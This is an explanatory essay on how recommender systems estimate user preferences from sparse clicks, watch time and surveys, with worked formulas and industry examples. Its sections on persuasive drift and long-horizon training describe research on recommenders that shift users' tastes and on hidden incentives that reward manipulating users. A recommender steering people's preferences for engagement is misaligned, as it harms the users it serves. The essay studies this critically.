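# Inferring user preferences from sparse feedback, and whether learned recommenders grow more persuasive

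## What a recommender observes, what it must guess, and what persuasive drift would mean

A recommender is a system that chooses a few items, out of very many, to show a person. Recommenders rank the posts on Facebook and X, the videos on YouTube and the pictures on Pinterest, along with much of the music, news and shopping on the internet. Their data record what a person did, such as clicks, seconds of watching, and occasional ratings or survey answers, but not what the person wants. The system uses this record to estimate how the person would react to items they have never seen, and it shows the items with the best estimates.

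Critics worry that a recommender trained on people's behaviour serves them badly, because people often do things they do not want to do. They also worry that a recommender trained year after year on people's responses gets better at persuading them. Both worries depend on what happens between the moment someone opens an app and the next round of training.

### One request, from opening the app to retraining

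X, formerly Twitter, released the code of its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). The documentation, updated in May (X, 2026), describes how the software handles a request. It first fetches the user's recent likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from those accounts and from others. To find posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, a model converts the user and every post into lists of numbers and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts they have blocked or muted.

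A second model takes each surviving post and predicts the probability of fifteen reactions, among them a like, a reply, a repost, a click, a pause to read, a block and a report. A value formula, meaning a weighted sum of predicted reactions, turns the fifteen probabilities into one score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{reaction}_i)$$

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The software makes some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of posts by an author who already appears several times, and then shows the posts with the highest scores.

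X's documentation gives no values for the weights, but an earlier release did. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, a 2023 analysis from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports a reading of them by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist. In his reading, a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered for 75. To illustrate with invented probabilities, a photograph of a friend's garden with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.054, or about 0.10. A quarrel with a 2% chance of each scores 0.01 + 0.54, or 0.55. The quarrel scores about five times higher, even though the user is five times more likely to like the photograph.

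Most large recommenders share this outline. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis by academics and engineers from several platforms, describes two passes and often a third. The first cuts a pool of up to billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand. The second, ranking, scores each remaining item. The third, re-ranking, compares the remaining items with one another, for instance to avoid showing ten posts on one topic. At Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, the re-ranking software builds about 70 lists from 60 candidates and picks one whole list, according to *SWIM* (2026).

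Then the app logs what the user does, and the log becomes training data for the next version of the prediction model. The log contains reactions only to items that earlier versions selected, so each new model's training data depends on the models before it.

Before a new version reaches everyone, staff usually run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions of the system. *SWIM* reports such a test on Kuaishou's main feed, with 5% of traffic for seven days. The new re-ranker raised time in the app by 0.351% and seven-day retention, a measure of whether users come back on later days, by 0.048%. The average user spends more than two hours a day in the app, so 0.351% comes to roughly 25 seconds. Companies constantly release changes with effects this small, and any growth in a feed's hold on people would probably come from many of them adding up.

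### Plentiful clicks, scarce opinions

The first recommenders asked users to rate items. GroupLens, which sorted posts on the discussion network Usenet in the mid-1990s, collected ratings entered with a single keystroke, and Netflix began with star ratings. *Beyond Engagement*, an account by the non-profit Partnership on AI of a 2020 workshop with platform staff and researchers, explains that this did not last because most people would not rate every post they read or film they watched. Designers turned to clicks and purchases, and by the mid-2000s Google News used a reader's click history to choose stories.

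Explicit feedback is an opinion that the user gives on purpose, such as a rating, a thumbs up or a survey answer. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the system treats as a sign of preference, though the user never offered it as one. Engagement is behaviour that the system can log, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. Stray and colleagues write that behavioural data is many orders of magnitude more plentiful than data from surveys and paid annotation. User controls do little to narrow this gap, since workshop participants who ran recommenders told the Partnership on AI that only one or two percent of their users ever adjust one.

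Even implicit feedback, the plentiful kind, covers only a tiny share of the items a recommender could show. Suppose a person looks at 300 posts a day on a service that gains ten million new posts a day. Even if scrolling past counts as a reaction, he has reacted to only 0.003% of them. The system has to rank the candidates before he sees any, so it needs a score for each one. Nearly all of those scores are guesses based on his reactions to other items and other people's reactions to the same item.

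The reactions also need interpreting. A person may stay on an article because he likes it or because he reads slowly. Stray and colleagues point out that if older users read more slowly, reading time will overstate their satisfaction. In *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, conceded that no single prediction is a perfect gauge of a post's value to a user, and said that Meta therefore combines many predictions, some from behaviour and some from surveys. Each is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for what the designers or the users want.

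### Four meanings of "preference"

A man might pick up his phone at half past eleven most nights, watch strangers quarrel for forty minutes, and regret it most mornings. His regret makes it unclear whether he prefers to watch, even though he keeps doing it.

His behaviour in the moment suggests that he prefers quarrels, because he watched those videos to the end. His stated opinion is the answer he gives when asked in a survey at breakfast whether they were worth his time. He probably says no, which may also be the answer he finds less embarrassing. His judgement on reflection is what he would want from the feed if he were rested, knew the cumulative effect of these evenings and thought it over. He might want one quarrel and then something dull. His long-run benefit depends on how his sleep, mood and marriage fare, and he could be wrong about that even on reflection.

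These distinctions roughly follow Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), a philosophical paper on what AI systems should be aligned with. Gabriel finds problems with every candidate. Behaviour is observable, but many different sets of wants would produce the same behaviour. A man who spends forty minutes on quarrels may love conflict, or he may be unable to sleep. People also choose things that harm them, and they lower their hopes to fit their circumstances, which would matter a good deal for someone whose feed has offered little but quarrels for years. Informed preference avoids some of these problems, but somebody has to decide how to correct the observed choices, and behaviour logs can't be used to determine how. Well-being is even harder to observe directly, although people broadly agree on parts of it, such as health and social relationships.

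*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that preferences are the wrong target. On its account, people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of these. On this view, what the man watches and his breakfast answer are both indirect evidence of his values, norms and reasons, though they differ in quality.

How behaviour and considered preference come apart can be made exact. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start from a guest who empties a bowl of potato chips and a host who wonders whether to refill it. They model a user as two decision-makers. After each item, with probability $p$, an impulsive self moves straight on to the next. Otherwise a considered self decides. The considered self gets an average value $\bar v$ per item for as long as it still wants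 more, which after each item it does with probability $q$; from then on further items are worth nothing to it. Every item costs $W$, the worth of whatever else the person could be doing. It follows from these assumptions that

$$\text{expected session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{expected net benefit} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

With $q = 0.9$, $\bar v = 1.5$, $W = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, the session lasts 11 items and the net benefit is 4. If more gripping content raises $p$ to 0.8, the session grows to 14 items but the benefit falls to 1. At $p = 0.9$ the benefit would be −4, so the considered self, which decides whether to open the app, stays away. Staff who tracked only session length would see steady growth until the user stopped opening the app. If $p$ instead stays at 0.5 and better content raises $q$ to about 0.92, the session also lasts 14 items,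 but the benefit rises to 5.5. Staff therefore can't tell from session length alone whether a longer session has helped the user.

The platform in this model tries to make its users happy, so greed does not cause the failure. But the model assumes that a user's considered self forecasts correctly, so it can't explain a man who comes back every night even though each evening as a whole leaves him worse off. Explaining his behavior requires a bad forecast or a habit.

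The intended preference is whichever of the four meanings a system is supposed to serve, and the size of the gap depends on which one is chosen. If wanting means watching, a feed that maximizes watch time gives people what they want almost by definition.

### Persuasive drift and its possible causes

Persuasive drift is growth over time in a system's power to change what people choose or believe, whatever the cause. A feed that shifts everyone's taste by the same amount each year may have a great deal of influence, but it shows no drift because that influence isn't growing.

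Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, supply a measure of the level. Let $z(u)$ be the data that describe person $u$ if a platform carries on as it is, and $z_f(u)$ the data that would describe the same person if the platform took action $f$, such as a change to its ranking. Performative power is the average distance between the two, for the action that makes it largest:

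$$\sup_{f} \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal U|}\sum_{u \in \mathcal U} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}\big(z(u), z_f(u)\big)\big]$$

The distance can be measured in minutes watched, purchases or answers to a political survey, and power over one of these does not necessarily mean power over another. In their analysis, personalization raises this power, while competition and outside options lower it. Persuasive drift would be a rise in this measured power from one year to the next.

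In practice, a researcher would compare the actual feed with a simple one, such as a chronological feed. The difference between them depends on the prediction model, the users, the pool of items and the value formula, and a change in any of these could increase it.

The model may get better at finding items that already work on a person. Their taste for quarrels may not have changed, but last year's model found them three a night and this year's finds ten. To detect this, one would randomly assign users to the old or the new model, keep the items and the formula the same, and compare the two groups over the first days, before either model has had time to change anybody. Meta (2025) told investors that better recommendations had led to 5% more time on Facebook and 10% more on Threads in the third quarter of that year. Better selection is a natural explanation, but it is the company's own,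 and the other causes could produce the same rise in total hours.

A recommender may also change what a user wants through what it shows them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) call this an induced preference shift in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. To test for one, researchers can keep the model fixed, randomly assign users to either its feed or a plain one for some months, and then offer both groups identical items. If the groups choose differently, their preferences differ. The plain group is necessary because tastes change anyway. Carroll and colleagues approximate this "natural" change by how preferences would evolve under a recommender that picks at random. A shift counts as persuasive drift only if it also leaves people easier to influence, or if newer models produce more of it than older ones did.

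A change in who the users are can look like a change in a given user's interests. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, separate the two. If inflammatory posts drive moderate readers away, the average remaining reader likes inflammatory posts more, even though no individual's interests have changed. Researchers therefore have to follow the same individuals, including those who quit. Simionato, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, similarly warn companies that a product change can look good in the short term and neutral in the long term, but still lose value because users leave. Automated test accounts avoid the problem of users quitting, but they can't show whether a recommender changes users' interests because, as Stray and colleagues note, a bot's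 interests are fixed.

Producers also learn what the system rewards. If videos of quarrels spread widely, more people will film quarrels and film them more skilfully, and the feed will hold users' attention more strongly even if the model and audience stay the same. One could check for this by having the current model rank an archive of older items. If the effect falls back to its former level, the new items were responsible. An ordinary A/B test would miss this change because both groups of users receive items from the same pool.

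Finally, staff change what the recommender optimizes, a choice that Stray and colleagues stress is made by people working in teams. In the invented example above, cutting the weight of a reply from 27 to 1 puts the garden ahead of the quarrel, 0.052 to 0.03, though no model has learned anything. Such a change would appear as a sudden shift on a known date, and applying the old weights to the same predictions would reverse it. Outsiders rarely have the records needed to check either.

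The four causes also affect one another. Producers respond to a new formula, the model trains on reactions to what they make, and users get used to the result. An experiment that isolates one cause measures that cause's effect, but the separate effects need not add up to the total change.

### Training for the next reaction and training for the long run

Engineers train a myopic system to maximize only the response to the next item. It will show the man a quarrel if that is what he is most likely to watch now, without accounting for how tired he will be tomorrow. A long-horizon system maximizes the sum of responses over many steps, usually through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's choices according to the rewards that follow them. Such a system might show him something less gripping tonight because people who sleep come back more often. It might equally learn to show him quarrels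 for a few weeks because doing so turns casual viewers into devoted ones.

That second possibility is why long-horizon training worries researchers. Carroll and colleagues point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or because people who hold them react more strongly. A system rewarded for next month's engagement scores higher by moving users towards those tastes, even if no one intended it. Stuart Russell had warned of the same incentive in 2019.

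Myopic training removes the reward for such an investment, but a system can still shift a user's tastes as a by-product of seeking the next click. The reward can also return through model selection. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when some behaviour would improve performance but the learner acts as if it would not. An outer process that compares whole models by their later results can reveal that incentive, even if each model trains only on the next response, as they showed with an automated outer process in toy environments. A company that trains rankers myopically and then keeps whichever does best on seven-day retention is doing something similar by hand, though whether such coarse selection could favour rankers that change people is an open question.

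Stray and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most deployed recommenders were myopic. Since then, at least some companies have moved towards using later rewards, though not full planning. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest ranker that predicts whether users will return to a picture they saved, on the same day or within a week. In a two-month test with around 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited pictures rose by 0.95% to 1.42%, with the larger gains at the seven-day mark. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), also from Pinterest, describes a method that trains on what users do after their immediate reaction. Its tests ran for three to four weeks. Stray and colleagues note that users may take three to six months to adapt fully to a change in a recommender. A slow change in what people want could therefore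 go almost unnoticed in a test of a few weeks.

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Measuring it requires answering two questions. The first is how much the proxy differs from the intended preference, which can be answered only after someone specifies which meaning of preference is intended. The second is whether a system's persuasive power grows as training continues, which requires measuring the same power at least twice, at different times.

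## How a few signals are extended to a full model of a user's preferences

Most methods for scoring items that a user has never seen use the reactions of other users whose recorded reactions resemble his. They assume that the resemblance extends to the unseen items. The methods differ mainly in what they count as a reaction and how much weight they give it.

### Filling in a table of ratings

Ratings can be arranged in a table with a row for every user and a column for every item. In 2006 Netflix published more than 100 million ratings that about 500,000 customers had given to some 17,000 films. The full table would have about 8.5 billion cells, so the ratings filled a little over 1% of it. Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict withheld ratings 10% more accurately than its own software.

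Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe the method behind their leading entry in the contest. Matrix factorization gives each user $u$ a list of numbers $p_u$ and each item $i$ a list $q_i$ of the same length, perhaps 20 to 100 numbers. The predicted rating is

$$\hat r_{ui} = \mu + b_i + b_u + q_i^{\top} p_u$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $b_i$ is how far the item's ratings usually land above or below that average, and $b_u$ is the same measure for the user's ratings. In an example from Koren and his co-authors, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more, and a critical viewer named Joe tends to give 0.3 less, so the estimate is 3.9 before accounting for Joe's particular tastes. The last term accounts for those tastes by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Without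 being given meanings for these numbers, the software searches for the values that minimize the squared error on the known ratings, plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared size of the numbers.

A tiny invented table shows how this fills a gap.

| | Quarrel video | Political debate | Garden film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Carla | 4 | ? | 2 |

The eight known ratings average 3. If we leave out the $b$ terms and use one number per person and one per item, the values 2, 1 and −2 for the three items and 1, −1 and 0.5 for Ana, Ben and Carla reproduce all eight ratings exactly. For example, Ana's rating of the debate is 3 + 1 × 1 = 4. For Carla's missing rating, the model predicts 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5.

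This could mean that Carla is half as keen on conflict as Ana, and that a debate has half as much conflict as a quarrel. But only Ana and Ben have rated the debate, so if Carla finds politicians tedious, the table doesn't show it.

The answer also depends on how simple the model is. With two numbers per person and per item instead of one, the model can match the eight known ratings perfectly with any value in the blank. The prediction then depends on the penalty, which favours the smallest numbers that fit. In this table, a light penalty leads back to 3.5. So part of the prediction for Carla comes from a general bias towards simple explanations, not from anything she told the system. The method succeeded because that bias works well on average.

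The predictions in the contest were also fairly rough. Netflix's own software had a root-mean-square error of 0.9514 stars on a five-star scale, and the prize required reducing that to 0.8563. With errors that large, the estimate for a single film can easily be wrong, but sorting thousands of films by these estimates is still much better than sorting them at random.

### Treating behaviour as evidence of varying strength

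The behaviour most services rely on contains almost no clear dislikes. A person who didn't watch a programme may have disliked it, never heard of it, or been at work. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, dealt with this by splitting each observation into a guess about preference and a degree of confidence in that guess.

Let $r_{ui}$ be the number of times user $u$ watched programme $i$, with 0.7 for someone who saw 70% of it once. The guess $a_{ui}$ is 1 if the user watched any of it and 0 if not. The confidence is $c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha r_{ui}$. The software then looks for the lists of numbers that minimize

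$$\sum_{u,i} c_{ui}\,\big(a_{ui} - q_i^{\top} p_u\big)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_u \lVert p_u\rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert q_i\rVert^2\Big)$$

The sum covers every pair of user and programme, including pairs with no viewing. With $\alpha = 40$, a value that worked well, a programme watched once in full has a confidence of 41 and one never watched has a confidence of 1. Predicting that someone would like a programme she hasn't watched therefore adds much less to the sum than predicting that she dislikes one she has watched in full.

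Hu and his co-authors tried a version of this on four weeks of records from about 300,000 television set-top boxes and 17,000 programmes. Fewer than 1% of the possible box-programme pairs had any recorded viewing. They adjusted the data with hand-chosen rules. Because a television may stay on after its owner falls asleep, they halved the weight of the third programme in a row on one channel and almost ignored the fifth. They also compressed very large counts, since a recorder can log the same series for hundreds of hours.

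To test the result, they ranked all programmes for each user and checked where the ones watched in the following week appeared, leaving out programmes the user had already seen. Lower percentiles are better, and a random ranking would average 50%. Ranking by popularity put the watched programmes at 16.5%, and the full model with 100 factors put them at 8.6%. Without the confidence weights, the same model scored 10.5%, rising to 13.4% when it treated viewing counts as ratings.

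The weighting clearly helps to predict viewing, but it is less clear that it helps to find out what people want, because it counts repetition as evidence of liking. Hu and his co-authors argue that a single event can have many causes, while a recurring one more probably reflects the user's opinion. That seems right for someone who follows a weekly drama. But for the man who watches quarrels every night and regrets it every morning, the same rule assigns the highest confidence to viewing that conflicts with his considered preference.

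Most rankers today use a neural network instead of the simple product of two lists, and predict many reactions instead of one. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes TikTok's survey model, which has a common design. A shared network takes in data about the user, the video and its author. Its output feeds several small networks, called heads, each of which predicts one possible survey answer, such as "I don't like it" or a complaint that the video is sexually suggestive. A value formula like X's then adds the weighted survey predictions to those for likes, follows and shares.

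A shared network can use what it has learned about users and videos in general to predict rare reactions. But if a single network trains on all reactions at once, the common ones largely determine what it learns.

### Fewer than a hundred answers per million views

Kuaishou shows a satisfaction question on about 0.5% of video views, and users respond to fewer than 2% of these questions (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). A million views therefore produce a million watch times, but only about 5,000 questions and fewer than 100 answers.

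Explicit feedback is also sparse in *KuaiLive-M3*, a public dataset of live-stream activity from the same company (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026). It covers 21,938 users over four weeks, with 35.8 million records of watching a stream and 25,403 answers to a question about how often Kuaishou should recommend the streamer. That is one answer for every 1,400 viewings, and little more than one per user. The data include over a million active streamers, so users have given an opinion on roughly one in 900,000 possible user-streamer pairs.

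Li and his colleagues built EASQ to keep the few survey answers from being outweighed by more plentiful signals. Viewers see a question at the bottom of the video about whether they are satisfied with it, and can answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The question appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so that people judge something they have seen. Someone who swipes away a long video after three seconds therefore never gets the question, although a quick exit may be the clearest sign of dissatisfaction.

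EASQ gives the survey data its own parameters. An early layer of Kuaishou's ranker turns a description $x$ of the user and the video into a list of numbers, $h = W_0 x$. EASQ adds a small correction, $h_{\text{LoRA}} = BAx$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. (LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation, a way to adjust large models with little computation.) For a layer of 512 by 512 numbers, a correction of rank 8 would have 8,192 parameters against the layer's 262,144, so a small number of survey answers is more likely to be enough to fit it.

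The system then splits into two branches with different inputs:

$$h_{\text{main}} = h + \text{sg}(h_{\text{LoRA}}), \qquad h_{\text{satis}} = \text{sg}(h) + h_{\text{LoRA}}$$

The operation sg, for "stop gradient", passes a value forward but blocks training from changing the parameters that produced it. The main branch, which trains on behaviour, can therefore use the correction without changing it, and the satisfaction branch, which trains on answers, can use the general patterns the ranker has learned without changing them. Each branch feeds a group of small networks and produces a score for the video, $\hat y$ in the main branch and $\hat s$ in the satisfaction branch.

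Both branches learn from pairs of videos. If a user's answers favour video $i$ over video $j$, the satisfaction branch has the loss $-\log \sigma(\hat s_i - \hat s_j)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred video's score rises relative to the other's. The main branch has the same loss for pairs in which the user's behaviour favours one video.

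So far the answers reach the main score only through the correction. A further loss applies them to it directly. Li and his co-authors adapted it from Direct Preference Optimization, a method for training language models on human choices between two outputs. For a preferred video $x^+$ and a less preferred video $x^-$,

$$\mathcal L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\hat y(x^+)}{\hat s(x^+)} - \log\frac{\hat y(x^-)}{\hat s(x^-)}\right]\right)$$

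Training on this loss changes only $\hat y$. It raises the preferred video's main score relative to the other's, and the update is stronger when the main branch separates the two videos less than the satisfaction branch does. This variation in strength must be slight in practice, because Kuaishou sets $\beta$ at 0.1. If the satisfaction branch scores the preferred video four times as high as the other and the main branch scores them equally, the update's strength is proportional to 0.53. If the two branches already agree, it is proportional to 0.50. The update seems to come mostly from the surveyed pair itself, with the satisfaction branch adding a small correction.

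Only the main score orders the feed. Li and his co-authors removed parts of the system one at a time. Each removal lowered accuracy on pairs of videos from the surveys, and removing the low-rank correction lowered it most. Giving the last loss too much weight also made the ranking worse.

They then ran an A/B test for seven days on 5.1% of traffic, in two parts of the app.

| Change against the existing ranker | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
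|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Time in the app | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| Forwarded videos | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

These are relative changes. If 60% of answers had been "satisfied" before, a 0.929% rise would bring that share to about 60.6%. Li and his co-authors call the improvements statistically significant but give no confidence intervals.

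The gains are small and all in the same direction, which makes them harder to interpret than a trade-off would be. Perhaps the survey answers helped Kuaishou find videos that people like better, and people watched more as a result. But the new ranker also had extra parameters and training losses that the control group's old ranker lacked. A comparison ranker with the same additions, trained on behaviour alone, would have helped to separate the value of the answers from the value of a bigger model. The test also doesn't show how EASQ would treat a video that people watch to the end and then mark "dissatisfied", which is the case where a survey matters most.

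Li and his co-authors checked the answers against behaviour and found that viewers who marked a video "satisfied" engaged with it more than they usually do, while those who marked it "dissatisfied" engaged less. The researchers take this as a sign that the answers are valid. It suggests that people don't press buttons at random, but it can't by itself show that the survey adds anything, because there would be no reason to collect answers that always agreed with behaviour.

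### When the survey method loses

Guo and her co-authors tested an earlier survey-based method, SAQRec, on their live-streaming data. SAQRec trains one model to predict who will answer a survey and another to predict how satisfied each user would be. It then freezes the satisfaction model and trains the final recommender on that model's estimates for all the pairs without a survey answer.

SAQRec scored 0.915 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1, while a recommender that used only viewing records scored 0.925. Guo and her co-authors attribute the lower score to sparse data. They say 25,403 answers were too few to train the two helper models, so the teacher probably passed on noise. Consistent with this explanation, three ordinary recommenders all improved, by 0.2% to 1.2% on average, when the researchers simply added the answers to each user's history as another kind of event.

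The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by varying the number of answers. The benchmark's set-up may also have contributed. Each model had to pick out a held-out streamer from among 99 others the user had never interacted with. A model can do well by recognizing the kind of streamer the user watches. A satisfaction model is meant to separate the streamers he is glad to see from those he merely watches, and the benchmark gives little credit for that.

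SAQRec did better on Kuaishou's private survey data, where it was the strongest competitor to EASQ on most measures. A method that extrapolates from survey answers may need a minimum number of them to do more good than harm, but neither paper identifies that minimum.

### Who answers

Even a large number of answers can mislead if the people who give them differ from the people who don't. Suppose 1,000 people watch a video, and 600 are satisfied and 400 are not. Satisfied viewers answer a survey 4% of the time and dissatisfied viewers 1% of the time. The company then receives 24 satisfied answers and 4 dissatisfied ones, so 86% of the answers are satisfied, compared with 60% of the viewers.

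Propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each answer by the probability that the company would receive it. A satisfied answer counts for 1/0.04 = 25 viewers, and a dissatisfied one for 1/0.01 = 100. The weighted totals are 600 satisfied and 400 dissatisfied viewers, which gives the correct estimate of 60% satisfied.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, brought this technique into recommendation from medical statistics, where researchers face the same problem when doctors choose which patients get a drug. If $\delta_{ui}$ is the error of a prediction and $P_{ui}$ the probability of observing the true rating, the estimate of the average error over all $U$ users and $I$ items is

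$$\hat R = \frac{1}{U\cdot I}\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{observed}} \frac{\delta_{ui}}{P_{ui}}$$

Each pair enters the sum with probability $P_{ui}$ and is then weighted by $1/P_{ui}$, so on average it counts once. The estimate is therefore right on average if the probabilities are correct and none is zero.

One experiment started with a complete table of simulated film ratings and revealed about 5% of them, mostly high ones. It then compared two sets of predictions. The first wrongly predicted five stars for some one-star films, and the second did the same for an equal number of four-star films. The first set was worse, with a true average error of 0.102 compared with 0.026 for the second. Judged by the revealed ratings alone, however, the first set appeared far better, with an error of 0.011 compared with 0.173, because people in the simulated data rarely rated one-star films and so few of the mistakes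 about them were detected. Weighting the revealed ratings recovered the true errors.

In that experiment they had set the probabilities themselves, but a company has to estimate them. Yu and colleagues do this at TikTok with another neural network, which predicts whether a user will submit an answer. They found that one of its most important inputs is how many surveys the user has submitted before. After launch, the survey model reduced reports by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. Reports and dislikes happen outside the survey, so the model had learned something that applies beyond the survey answers, although the people who press "report" may well be the same sort of people who fill in surveys.

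Such a network works when the chance of answering depends on things the company can see. Suppose half of 1,000 viewers are heavy users, who answer 4% of the time, and half are light users, who answer 1% of the time. If 80% of the heavy users and 40% of the light users are satisfied, the total is again 600. The company gets 16 satisfied and 4 dissatisfied answers from heavy users, and 2 satisfied and 3 dissatisfied answers from light users, so the raw satisfaction rate is 72%. Because the company knows whom it asked and who replied, it can calculate each group's response rate. Weighting the answers to correct for the difference gives 60%.

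In the original example of 1,000 viewers, the chance of answering depends on the viewer's opinion. The company has 28 answers and doesn't know the opinions of the other 972 viewers. If satisfied and dissatisfied viewers look alike in the data, its network will give everyone the same 2.8% chance of answering. Every answer then gets the same weight, and the estimate stays at 86%. But the same 28 answers could have come from 300 satisfied viewers who answer 8% of the time and 700 dissatisfied viewers who answer 0.57% of the time. Modelling can't distinguish that population from one that is 86% satisfied without further information.

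One common way of estimating the probabilities, which *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) describes, uses Bayes' rule. For satisfied viewers it gives

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{satisfied}) = \frac{P(\text{satisfied}\mid\text{answer})\,P(\text{answer})}{P(\text{satisfied})} = \frac{0.857 \times 0.028}{0.6} = 0.04$$

That number is right, but the calculation requires the 60% that the company wanted to find out. The company would have to get that figure another way, such as by paying a random sample of viewers to answer every question.

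Dependence of this kind is probably common. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) gives the example of listeners who rate the songs they love or hate and seldom rate the rest. *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that the assumption that visible features account for the difference is untestable. Guo and her co-authors distributed their survey at random among eligible users, but still warn that those who responded may differ from those who didn't. EASQ's training losses do not correct for which users respond.

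Correct weights make the estimate noisy. In the example, each dissatisfied answer stands for 100 viewers. Chance could easily produce 2 or 6 such answers instead of 4, which would change the estimate to 75% or 50%. Engineers often set a minimum for the probabilities so that no single answer counts for too much. A higher minimum makes the estimate steadier but moves it closer to the biased raw figure.

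### People with almost no history

A new user has an empty row in the table. In matrix factorization, the penalty on large numbers keeps the user's list at zero until they react to something, so the system predicts the average for every item, adjusted for the item's popularity. Each reaction then shifts the estimate. In the one-number model above, with the items' numbers fixed and a penalty of $\lambda = 1$, Carla's predicted rating for the debate is 3 before she rates anything. It rises to 3.4 after she gives the quarrel 4 stars, and to 3.44 after she also gives the garden film 2 stars.

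Koren and colleagues describe two ways to form an initial list of numbers representing a user's tastes when she has given few or no ratings. The system can build the list from items she has bought or browsed, even if she has rated none of them. It can also learn a list for each attribute, such as an age group or a postcode, and add up the lists that apply to her, so that she starts with the tastes of people like her. When Yu and colleagues measured which inputs mattered most for personalizing their survey predictions, the top three were language, region and type of device. A prediction about how one person would answer may therefore depend largely on how people with the same kind of phone in the same country have answered.

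Even a short history can be enough for useful estimates. Hu and colleagues found that, in their television data, accuracy was clearly worse for users with almost no viewing history but nearly the same for everyone else. They suspect that heavy viewing often comes from several people sharing one television, which would cancel the benefit of more data. New items can be harder to model than new users. In the live-streaming data, 60% of the streams had only one viewer among the sampled users, so there was little data from other viewers to use. Sensors that track gaze or pupil size could collect more data per minute from a new user, at least in a headset.

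A language model trained on a lot of text about films can take three titles someone enjoyed, describe the taste they suggest, and rank other films by their descriptions, without a table of other users' ratings. Guo and her co-authors also asked people in their survey to explain their answers, for example what they liked most about a streamer. They suggest that language models could use these explanations to simulate the preferences of people who gave none, but they don't test it. A sentence such as "she talks too much about money" carries more information than a thumbs down. But a profile written from three titles is still a guess based on what people who like those titles tend to like, and its fluency may make it look better founded than it is.

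### What a held-out test measures

Researchers usually judge all these methods by hiding some of the recorded reactions and checking how well a model predicts them. The hidden reactions have the same gaps as the rest of the log. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) examines whether such tests at least rank models correctly.

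They trained 45 models in about a hundred configurations and ranked them twice. One ranking came from ordinary held-out data. The other came from much denser feedback, which researchers had collected by asking or showing people far more items than they would have met on their own. The agreement between two rankings can run from −1, for exactly opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones. (The measure is Kendall's τ.)

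For films, the dense feedback came from 51 users of the site MovieLens, who said how interested they would be in watching each film on a long list. The best agreement between any test design and this feedback was 0.43, so about 71% of pairs of models came out in the same order under both. For the ten films at the top of a list, which matter most to a user, the best agreement was 0.29. The model that did best on the dense feedback placed 40th under the test design that agreed most closely with that feedback.

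For short videos from Kuaishou, the agreement was negative under every design, between −0.17 and −0.59. A researcher who picked the model with the better held-out score would have been wrong more often than right. Parajuli and colleagues caution that the data lacked a usable time order, that some of their models treated watch time as if it were a rating, and that they didn't isolate these effects. The reversal may reflect this dataset more than held-out tests in general, but it shows that a test can fail this badly without any sign of it in the sparse data.

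Denser data would fix that kind of failure, but the model could still be predicting the wrong thing. The dense Kuaishou table is 99.6% complete for 1,411 users and 3,327 videos, but it records the share of each video that each person watched, so a model with a perfect score on it would be perfect at predicting watching. The MovieLens users did give opinions, but about films they might watch, not about whether they were glad afterwards.

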